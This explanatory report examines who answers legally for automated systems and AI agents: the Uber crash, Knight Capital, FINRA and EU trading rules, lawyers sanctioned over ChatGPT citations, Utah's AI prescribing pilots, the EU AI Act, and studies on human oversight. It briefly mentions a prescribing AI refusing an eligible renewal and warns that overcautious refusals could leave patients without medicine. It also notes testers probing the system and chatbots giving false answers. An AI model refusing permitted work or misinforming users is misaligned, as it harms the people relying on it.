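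The case offers little guidance on remote assistants, who do not have to watch the road between requests. A prosecutor would need to show that one wrong answer caused a death and was far worse than an ordinary mistake. That might be possible if the assistant had clicked "No" without looking at the picture, but probably not if they had misread it.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame an automated system's failure on a human who had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator light misled the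 operators about a valve that had stuck open.

The Uber prosecution fits this description in part. Uber chose the software, switched off the Volvo's emergency braking and removed the second operator, yet only Vasquez got a criminal record. But she deserved some of the blame, because she had a real chance to prevent the crash and chose to look away from the road for long periods. It was unfair that prosecutors charged nobody else.

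Other cases fit less well. Dinter had more control over Warren's admission than Simon did, and the lawsuit also named his hospital. After the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, prosecutors pursued the company, which admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash and the driver, who had been using its Autopilot driver-assistance system, two-thirds responsible. Under German and British rules, victims first seek compensation from an insurer, so the supervisor is unlikely to bear the financial loss.

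Elish's claim therefore seems strongest for criminal law. Civil courts can divide responsibility between several parties, but a prosecutor must prove a particular defendant's guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A video of someone looking at a phone makes that fairly easy, while showing that a staffing decision five months earlier was a crime is much harder. Control rooms may widen this gap, because they can record everything an operator sees and clicks but rarely record how managers chose the number of operators.

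Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 allows a court to convict an organisation if a gross failure in how it manages its activities causes a death and senior managers played a substantial part in that failure. A British prosecutor with the NTSB's evidence about Uber could at least have considered such a charge, though convictions of large companies are rare.

### Does personal liability keep people attentive?

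The main reply to Elish is that supervisors pay more attention if they can be personally punished. A crash does not endanger a remote supervisor, and insurance covers the damages, so without some personal risk a bored supervisor could easily stop paying attention. An employer also cannot watch everyone all the time, and the supervisor may be the only person who can stop a particular accident.

This is plausible for deliberate choices such as watching television at work, but the Uber case shows its limits. Operators there already risked dismissal for using a phone. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 of them doing so and dismissed nine. Neither that risk nor Arizona's ban on watching video while driving stopped Vasquez, probably because the chance of getting caught on any one trip was small. Research on crime similarly suggests that people respond more to the likelihood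 of punishment than to its severity.

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. These alerts address distraction more directly than a prison sentence years later, because they interrupt it while there is still time to brake.

Threats of punishment are even less useful against honest lapses, because people do not choose to become less vigilant during a long shift. A frightened assistant may refuse every difficult request and leave cars blocking the road. Fear of punishment also discourages people from reporting their mistakes, and companies need those reports to fix confusing screens and bad procedures.

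Aviation's "just culture" principle is a sensible compromise. The EU's 2014 regulation on reporting aviation incidents protects staff from punishment for honest mistakes in keeping with their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or wilful violations. A similar rule for remote supervision would still have allowed a case against Vasquez for watching television. It would protect an assistant who misread a blurred picture, while the company would remain responsible for the picture's quality.

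## Licensed people who already answer for software in trading, law and medicine

A remote assistant who gives a careless answer can be fired, but usually has no licence that could be revoked. Some traders, lawyers and doctors are licensed, and they can lose their licences over work done by software they were responsible for. Of these credentials, only the traders' registration includes requirements that a regulator wrote specifically for people who oversee automated systems. Lawyers and doctors answer for software under professional rules that mostly predate it.

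### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, described the cause in a 2013 order. Knight was updating the software that sent its orders to stock exchanges, and a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. On that server, incoming orders triggered an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. While handling 212 customer orders, the system sent over four million orders to the market and traded 397 million shares.

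People had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not set them up as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading had gone wrong, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made them run the old function too. Knight had no written procedures to guide staff. The company paid a $12 million penalty, and the SEC charged no individual.

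### The American exam for algorithm staff

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates American brokerage firms under the SEC's oversight. It already required traders to register, and FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-21* (2016) explains how it extended that requirement to people who develop trading algorithms from January 2017. Staff must pass the Series 57 exam if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithm that generates orders for shares and similar securities, or if they supervise that work day to day. The requirement is now in FINRA Rule 1220.

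If a head trader designs a strategy and a lead developer directs the programmers who build it, both must register, but a junior programmer normally need not. If the firm buys a finished algorithm instead, the person who monitors its performance must still be a registered trader, even if nobody at the firm changes the code. That person has much the same job as an agent supervisor.

The exam has 50 multiple-choice questions, mostly on trading rules. FINRA sets it, whereas robotaxi companies test their own staff. FINRA can also fine, suspend or bar anyone on its register, and a prospective employer can look up their disciplinary record.

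The exam would probably not have saved Knight. FINRA exempts technology staff who connect an algorithm to the firm's other systems, which roughly describes the technician who missed the eighth server, and knowing the trading rules doesn't help anyone install software. According to the SEC's order approving the exam requirement, FINRA was concerned about different problems, such as algorithms that failed to check orders for accuracy, which better-informed developers might prevent.

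### Europe's kill switch and Britain's certificate

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, in force for trading firms since January 2018, comes closer to requiring what Knight lacked. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". Compliance staff must have access to it or be in direct contact with someone who does. Both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk team must monitor it in real time, and alerts must arrive within five seconds of a problem.

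A kill switch cannot reverse completed trades. At Knight, it would have left the company holding billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares, but pressing it after five minutes would have avoided most of the damage.

The regulation also requires firms to have enough staff who understand their algorithms, strategies, testing and legal obligations. It does not set an exam, so each firm judges its staff's competence. Every year, the firm must test whether its systems can cope with twice the highest volumes of the previous six months. Robotaxi regulators could require a similar test, as long as it included the remote assistants as well as the software.

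Britain kept these requirements after leaving the EU. Its Financial Conduct Authority also requires employers to issue a yearly certificate of fitness for the role to anyone who approves a trading algorithm for use, approves changes to it or monitors whether it complies with the rules. Waymo certifies its assistants in a similar way, but a British employer must also ask previous employers for references covering the past six years, including disciplinary findings. A careless employee therefore can't easily start afresh at another firm. The Authority can also fine or ban the person directly.

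The scheme may become less demanding, because the British Treasury proposed in July 2025 to remove it from statute so that regulators could replace it with more flexible rules.

### Which individuals regulators have punished

Regulators have rarely punished individuals for supervising software badly, and most of those they punished were senior. In 2014, the SEC penalised two executives at Wedbush Securities, a brokerage that let customers send orders to the exchanges without adequate checks. Together they paid just over $85,000, and the firm paid $2.44 million. In 2023, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 for failing to properly supervise the supplier responsible for a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts in 2018.

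Criminal cases have usually involved deliberate misconduct. Michael Coscia, for example, received a three-year prison sentence in 2016 for using an algorithm to place orders he intended to cancel, which misled other traders.

Regulators penalized managers in the Wedbush and TSB cases, whereas only the operator in the car faced charges in the Uber prosecution. One reason is that financial regulators can act against managers who fail to supervise without having to prove a crime. British law goes further by requiring banks to name in advance a senior manager responsible for each important area. But two cases are too few to show that holding managers responsible makes them supervise software better.

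### AI agents in brokerage firms

FINRA's annual oversight report of December 2025 was its first to treat AI agents as a separate topic, according to the law firm Debevoise's summary, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Ruppert, the FINRA executive in charge of regulatory operations, then described the kinds of agents that firms were beginning to explore in a post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. They included agents that analyse the market, generate a strategy and carry out trades. The post created no new requirements, but Ruppert reminded firms that FINRA's rules are meant to be technology-neutral.

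FINRA's 2016 registration rule may already apply to some people who supervise AI agents. It defines an algorithmic trading strategy as an automated system that generates or routes orders, with an exception for simple routing. An AI agent that sends its own orders to buy shares seems to meet this definition, so the person who monitors it would need to pass the exam the rule requires. A person who directs a coding agent to rewrite the strategy's logic would probably need to pass it too, because FINRA requires this of someone who directs an outside contractor to do the same work.

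An agent that only recommends trades falls outside the definition, even if an employee follows every recommendation. A firm can therefore avoid the rule by putting a person between the software's decision and the trade, even if that person contributes little. California's lighter rules for remote assistants leave a similar gap.

FINRA's latest advice would keep most agents out of trading. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) describes the report that FINRA published on 7 December. A quarter of member firms now report using generative AI tools, twice the share of a year earlier. Among other things, FINRA suggests keeping detailed activity logs, establishing clear authority to shut an agent down, and giving agents no access to systems for trading, payments or changing customers' accounts. This advice is cautious and probably right for general-purpose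 agents, but it is not binding. It also leaves firms to decide who has the authority to shut an agent down and what that person needs to know.

### Lawyers and their assistants

Lawyers have long had to supervise the people who help them. Under Rule 5.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which almost every state has adopted in some form, a lawyer who manages a firm or supervises other lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that those lawyers follow the profession's rules. Rule 5.3 imposes a similar duty for help from nonlawyers. In 2012, the association changed that rule's title from nonlawyer "assistants" to nonlawyer "assistance", which makes the rule easier to apply to outside services and software.

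These duties are narrower than vicarious liability, because a supervising lawyer does not automatically answer for every mistake an assistant makes. Under Rule 5.3, the lawyer is responsible for an assistant's misconduct if they ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to avoid or reduce the harm and did nothing. Separately, the lawyer can face discipline for failing to make reasonable efforts to supervise.

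The association applied these rules to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. Managers should set clear policies on AI and make sure lawyers and other staff are trained. Lawyers must understand what a tool can and can't do, and how much of its output they need to check depends on the tool and the task. A list of ideas for questioning a witness needs less checking than a brief with 30 citations. The opinion is advisory, and state authorities and courts decide whom to punish.

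In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner's lawsuit in a federal court in Alabama, the judge sanctioned a supervising lawyer over false citations that a colleague had taken from ChatGPT. The colleague, a partner at the law firm Butler Snow, which was defending the state's former prisons commissioner, had added the citations to two motions without checking them. The supervisor, William Lunsford, led the practice group and had his name on the motions, but he had not used ChatGPT. In July 2025, the judge publicly reprimanded both men and a third lawyer from the firm, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

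The judge found that Butler Snow had taken reasonable steps to prevent such misuse, so she did not sanction the firm. With driverless cars, the company usually answers to the regulator, while the remote supervisor remains anonymous.

Courts can enforce this duty fairly easily because opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look up each cited case and can readily check whether it exists. Few other people who supervise AI have an opponent checking their work. Lawyers' experience also suggests that personal liability only partly prevents carelessness. By the end of 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had logged more than 500 court decisions worldwide about false material generated by AI. Many involved people without a lawyer, and nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem, but plenty of the offenders were lawyers who knew they could lose their licences.

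### Utah's staged supervision of AI prescribing

Utah has gone further than most places in letting AI do work that normally requires a medical licence. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product if the agency that regulates the industry agrees.

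In October 2026, the state began a one-year pilot with a company called Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne. Patients photograph their faces and answer questions about their medical history, and the app calculates how severe the acne is. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the pilot accepts only mild to moderate cases and that the app refers others to a doctor. Oversight loosens in three stages, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*:

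1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

This is a sensible structure because the AI has to build up a record before it gets more freedom. But 500 patients are too few to reveal rare mistakes. If the AI makes a serious mistake with a proportion *p* of patients, the chance of seeing none among *n* patients is

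$$(1-p)^n$$

If a mistake affects one patient in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that it affects none of the first 500. Even if the physician found no mistakes among the first 100 patients, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. A 3% error rate may be acceptable for acne creams, which seldom do lasting harm, but not for blood thinners.

The reviews also measure how often doctors agree with the AI, which is different from how often it is right. A doctor who sees the AI's recommendation first may approve it out of habit, as people in the Coventry experiment tended to follow a vehicle's signals. Airport security services test for this by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. Utah could add a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the review queue and count how many the doctors catch.

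### The earlier renewal pilot

Utah's first AI prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026 and covers only prescription renewals. *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, from Fierce Healthcare, reports that 191 drugs are eligible, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. The AI must pass a case to a doctor if the patient reports worrying symptoms or the drugs might interact.

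Accounts of the review stages differ. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes doctors checking the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's guide, describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then of a random sample of about 10%. The difference matters because, if 250 were the total for all 191 drugs, doctors would check on average little more than one renewal per drug before the AI began to act alone.

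#### A doctor's name without a doctor's liability

A licensed doctor can be the named prescriber for prescription renewals that Doctronic's AI authorises. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division promises not to discipline that doctor for relying on the AI, as long as the doctor acts only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

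This protects the doctor from being unfairly blamed or punished for a decision they never saw. But a patient who sees a doctor's name on a prescription may reasonably assume that the doctor considered it. It would be more honest to print the company's name and state that an AI authorised the renewal.

The main responsibility falls on the company instead. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance that explicitly covers its AI, according to Medical Economics (2026). Nolla's contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm that the AI's output causes. How courts would divide responsibility among a company, its AI and a supervising doctor is still unsettled, according to JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries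 of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*.

#### Early results

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, updated about three months after the Doctronic pilot began, reports no serious safety incidents. When the AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, the risk to the patient was at most "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the state considered harm to ordinary users unlikely.

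At that point, a clinician was still authorising every request, so the results mostly reflect a doctor and an AI working together and provide little evidence of how safe the AI would be alone. The state also did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited. Doctronic has to report how often its AI and the doctors agree, on refusals as well as approvals. Refusals matter because an overly cautious AI could leave someone without their blood pressure tablets. In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a reporter asked for a normally eligible renewal, and the system refused and passed the request to a doctor.

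#### What the doctors objected to

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. It complained that the state had not consulted it and warned that patients who renew without an assessment could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that its AI office consults practising specialists in the relevant field before it signs a healthcare agreement. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk.

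The board's warning about outdated treatment is reasonable, but it also applies to human doctors. As Doctronic's proposal notes, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. A fair test would therefore compare the AI with an ordinary renewal, which may take a busy doctor a few seconds, rather than with a full consultation.

The complaint about consultation is more persuasive, because the board's members can recognise a careless renewal and the state will need people like them to judge the AI's mistakes. Some doctors would go further and hold the AI itself to standards comparable to those for a medical licence.

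### What each credential covers

The table compares the American trading rule, lawyers' duties and the Utah pilots.

| | Trading | Law | Medicine in Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the credential | Designing, significantly modifying or supervising an algorithm that generates orders | Practising law, with or without AI | The state's agreement, which requires clinicians to review the AI's work |
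| Who tests the person | FINRA, on trading rules | State bar examiners, before the lawyer starts to practise | Medical examiners, before the doctor starts to practise |
| Whether the person can stop the system | Depends on the firm; the EU requires a kill switch | Yes, by not filing the document | Yes in the first stage; later, only after the AI has acted |

The trading rule is the most precise about who must register, so an employee can tell from a job description whether it applies to them. The lawyers' duty is much broader, since it covers any AI tool without a new rule for each one. But a lawyer who passed the bar exam in 1995 may never have taken a test on AI, and the same is true of a doctor who reviews Nolla's prescriptions.

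The power to stop the system also depends on what happens if the person does nothing. A brief that a lawyer forgets to review normally stays unfiled, and in the first stage of Nolla's pilot an unreviewed prescription stays unsent. But a faulty algorithm keeps trading if the trader fails to notice it, and from the 101st patient onwards Nolla's AI prescribes unless someone intervenes. The doctor's licence stays the same throughout, although the task changes from approving prescriptions to noticing mistakes.

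## What the law now demands of people and companies that run AI agents

Most people who supervise AI agents work outside licensed professions such as trading, law and medicine, so they have no professional licence to lose. General AI laws apply to them mainly through their employers. The most detailed of these laws, the European Union's AI Act of 2024, requires companies to put competent people in charge of certain AI systems but creates no licence or exam for those people. Its main oversight duties do not apply until December 2027.

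The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it at work. Suppose a logistics company uses two agents. A recruiter supervises one that reads job applications and rejects the weakest, and an accounts clerk supervises another that checks and pays suppliers' invoices. The Act's oversight rules will cover the recruiter's agent but probably not the clerk's.

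### What the provider builds and the deployer staffs

Article 14, as currently worded in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires providers to design systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must enable these people, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it isn't working properly, interpret its output, override or reverse its decisions, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

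The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. This demand is modest, because a recruiter who knows about automation bias can still approve every rejection.

The strictest rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. A deployer may not act on a match until two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

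The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the company using the AI system, to assign oversight to people who are competent, trained and properly supported, and who have the authority they need. They must be natural persons, so the company can't leave the job to a second AI agent. The company must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers before using it on them. If the company has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

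Of these requirements, authority and support can come only from the employer. A recruiter who sees that the agent is rejecting good candidates, but needs a manager's permission to reinstate them, lacks authority. One who has to review 2,000 rejections in an afternoon arguably lacks support. But the Act sets no limit on how many decisions or agents one person may oversee, and it leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of compliance. A chart identifies who has the job but doesn't show that they can do it.

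### A weaker duty to train

Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. It applies to AI systems generally, so it also covers an accounts clerk who uses one. The original version required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened the AI literacy duty in July 2026. Companies must now "take measures to support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Lawmakers said the stricter duty did not suit every company and particularly burdened small ones.

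Official guidance on competence is thin. The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*, written for the old Article 4, warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. The Commission has also told companies that they need no external training or certification. For high-risk systems, one of the Act's recitals, which are explanatory and not binding, says that competence includes an adequate level of AI literacy. This definition is nearly circular and would not help the logistics company decide whether its recruiter needs a two-hour course or a statistics degree.

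The Omnibus calls for Commission guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. In May, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) said that guidelines on providers' and deployers' obligations were still to come. Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had appeared by then, on quality management.

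The missing standards are one reason that lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, which would otherwise have started to apply in August 2026.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025; weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Oversight of high-risk uses such as recruitment (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 August 2028 |
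| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already in use | 2 August 2030 |

Private companies can keep using older high-risk systems without complying unless the design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of a product if the first one was lawfully on the market before the deadline, so a recruitment agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could remain exempt for years. However, developers keep replacing the language models inside their agents, and a new language model could well count as a significant design change and end the exemption.

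### Agents outside the high-risk class

The EU AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's existing definitions cover them, and that an agent has to meet the high-risk requirements only if it is classified as high-risk. The document describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary.

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, is itself such a product, or has an intended purpose on a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement. The list includes recruitment but not paying invoices, writing software or booking travel, so many of the most common office agents seem to fall outside the high-risk class. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements,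 but that estimate is several years old and of little use for judging agents.

Keeping a human in the loop does not exempt a system from the high-risk class, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft guidelines. The recruitment agent would be high-risk even if the recruiter approved every rejection. By contrast, software can fall outside FINRA's registration rule for traders if a person passes on its recommendations. Dividing the work among several small agents would not avoid the high-risk class either, because regulators would assess them as a whole, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*. If the logistics company builds the recruitment agent itself, it takes on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

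Classifying agents by purpose works less well when the purpose can change with every instruction. An office agent might tidy a manager's calendar and then rank job applicants. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a provider should therefore start by listing everything the agent does, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. It also concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. If that is right, better training for overseers would not make such agents lawful.

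No authority examines the recruiter. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system before selling it, and only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. National market surveillance authorities can investigate later. A company that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but the Act sets no penalty for an employee who oversees a system badly.

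### Britain, California and Singapore

Britain regulates automated decisions through data protection law, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended. Since February 2026, a significant decision about a person has counted as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The company must then tell the person about the decision and let them challenge it and obtain human intervention. The statute sets no qualifications for the human, but the regulator's guidance has long been that they should have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

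California's privacy regulations specify what a human reviewer must do for a decision to count as human. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing, must notify people and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology does not meet that test if a person knows how to interpret its output, reviews the output together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

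The EU requires the recruiter to be competent because the system is high-risk, whereas in California having a competent recruiter can exempt the system from the rules entirely. California's approach gives companies a reason to train their reviewers, but also a reason to exaggerate how carefully they review, and nobody checks their claims unless the state opens an investigation.

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises companies to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can use, and to require a person's approval at important points, such as before payments or irreversible actions. It also advises them to train overseers to recognise common failures and to audit whether the oversight works. This is the most useful advice of the four for the accounts clerk, but it is voluntary.

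| | Who must be competent | Who checks | Invoice agent covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 26 | Anyone the deployer assigns to oversee a high-risk system | The deployer; market surveillance authorities can investigate | No |
| Britain | A reviewer whose involvement the company calls meaningful | The company; the data protection regulator can investigate | Rarely, as it seldom makes significant decisions about people |
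| California | A reviewer whose involvement takes a system outside the rules | The business; the privacy agency or attorney general can investigate | No |
| Singapore | People who approve or monitor an agent's actions | The company | Yes, but voluntarily |

### Who pays for an agent's mistakes

An AI agent is not a legal person in any of these places, so a victim has to sue a person or a company. Air Canada tested this in a small case. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel.

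Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

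The decision does not bind other courts, and a chatbot that only answers questions is a simpler case than an agent that acts. But the tribunal's reasoning would easily apply to an agent that had sold Moffatt the wrong ticket. The tribunal did not need to identify a careless employee or ask whether anyone was supervising the chatbot.

California has since put a similar idea into law. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. The law does not make them automatically liable. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party was at fault.

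#### Agency law and negligence

In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf, and the principal is bound by what the agent does within its authority. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as its user's instrument, which cannot itself be an agent, so this rule does not apply directly to AI agents. The difference hardly matters for contracts, because most American states have adopted a uniform law under which automated systems can form a contract even if no human knew about it. If the logistics company's AI agent orders 500 pallets, the company has probably bought them.

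An employer is vicariously liable for a careless employee, but software cannot be careless in the legal sense. If an AI agent harms someone and no human made a mistake, the victim may have nobody to sue in negligence. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging the software's behaviour against an objective standard and holding the people and companies behind it responsible. They argue that replacing a human with an AI should not reduce the care a company owes.

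Andrew Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) explains why ordinary negligence law may leave victims of AI errors without compensation. Courts ask what a reasonable user would have foreseen and done, but AI errors can be hard to predict, and people may be unable to catch them in time. A court could therefore find that the user behaved reasonably. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) is sceptical about agency law for a related reason, because the law's usual remedies, such as monitoring agents and giving them incentives, may not work on software that makes opaque decisions very quickly.

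Ayres and Balkin have the better answer for victims, because the company chose to use the agent, profits from it and can insure against its mistakes. Selbst gives a good reason not to shift the loss onto the clerk.

The company that sold the software may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against Workday, a software company, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent by screening candidates for them. The court did not decide whether anyone had discriminated. The EU's new product liability directive lets people claim compensation from the manufacturer for physical injury or property damage, but it would not help someone who lost only a job or business income.

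#### Where the employee stands

An employee who supervises agents will usually face dismissal before any lawsuit. If the employee approves a forged invoice, the employer bears the loss, but English law allows the employer to recover it if the employee was careless. In *Lister v. Romford Ice* (1957), an employer's insurer recovered damages from a lorry driver who had reversed into his father. British insurers later agreed not to pursue such claims without evidence of collusion or wilful misconduct. California, by contrast, generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur through their work.

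Outsiders can sometimes sue the employee as well, particularly over physical injury. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, an employee who discriminates at work can be personally liable alongside the employer, and this could apply to a recruiter who approves biased rejections. California's AB 316 applies to any defendant who used the AI, so a supervisor there could not escape liability by arguing that the agent acted autonomously either. The supervisor could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the mistake, or that the employer had assigned too many approvals.

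Evidence for that second argument may be hard to find. A log normally records that the clerk clicked "approve" at 3.42 p.m., but not why the company gave one clerk 600 approvals a day. A moral crumple zone could form in an office this way, so supervisors would be wise to object in writing to an excessive workload.

### Do oversight rules protect anyone?

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, and that the policies legitimise flawed algorithms by creating a false sense of security. The policies also let agencies and vendors shift blame onto front-line workers.

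Green drew evidence on the first problem from experiments and government practice. In studies by Green and Yiling Chen, people who predicted defendants' behaviour with an algorithm's help did worse than the algorithm alone and were poor at judging when it was wrong. In Kentucky, judges who received risk scores were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. People therefore accepted bad advice and also rejected good advice for bad reasons.

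Better software may make the first kind of failure more common by encouraging the complacency that investigators cited in the Uber crash. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Article 14 for not addressing this risk.

The best reply comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used an algorithm's risk scores to decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although nobody had told them about the fault. Unlike an overseer who sees only an agent's own summary, the staff had other information about each family and experience in using it.

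*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, helps reconcile these results. Combining people and AI improved performance where people alone were better than the AI, but made it worse on average where the AI was better. An overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent a rare disaster.

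More recent studies mostly support Green on discrimination. In a 2025 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice, and they were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. Kyra Wilson and colleagues' *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates. With no advice, they picked white and non-white candidates at similar rates, but when the AI was severely biased, they followed its preferences up to about 90% of the time. Both experiments resemble the recruiter's job under Article 26, and they suggest that appointing a recruiter would do little to stop a biased agent.

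Evidence on agents that act is more mixed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so in more than 40%, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving steps to watching for trouble, which may be a better use of their attention. The study does not show how many mistakes they missed.

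Green's second claim, about legitimacy, is harder to test in an experiment, but the laws offer some support for it. California and Britain both relax their rules when a person is sufficiently involved, so a company benefits from having a reviewer even if the reviewer improves no decisions. This criticism applies less to the EU, where human involvement does not change a system's classification and Article 14 adds to separate requirements for accuracy, risk management and data quality.

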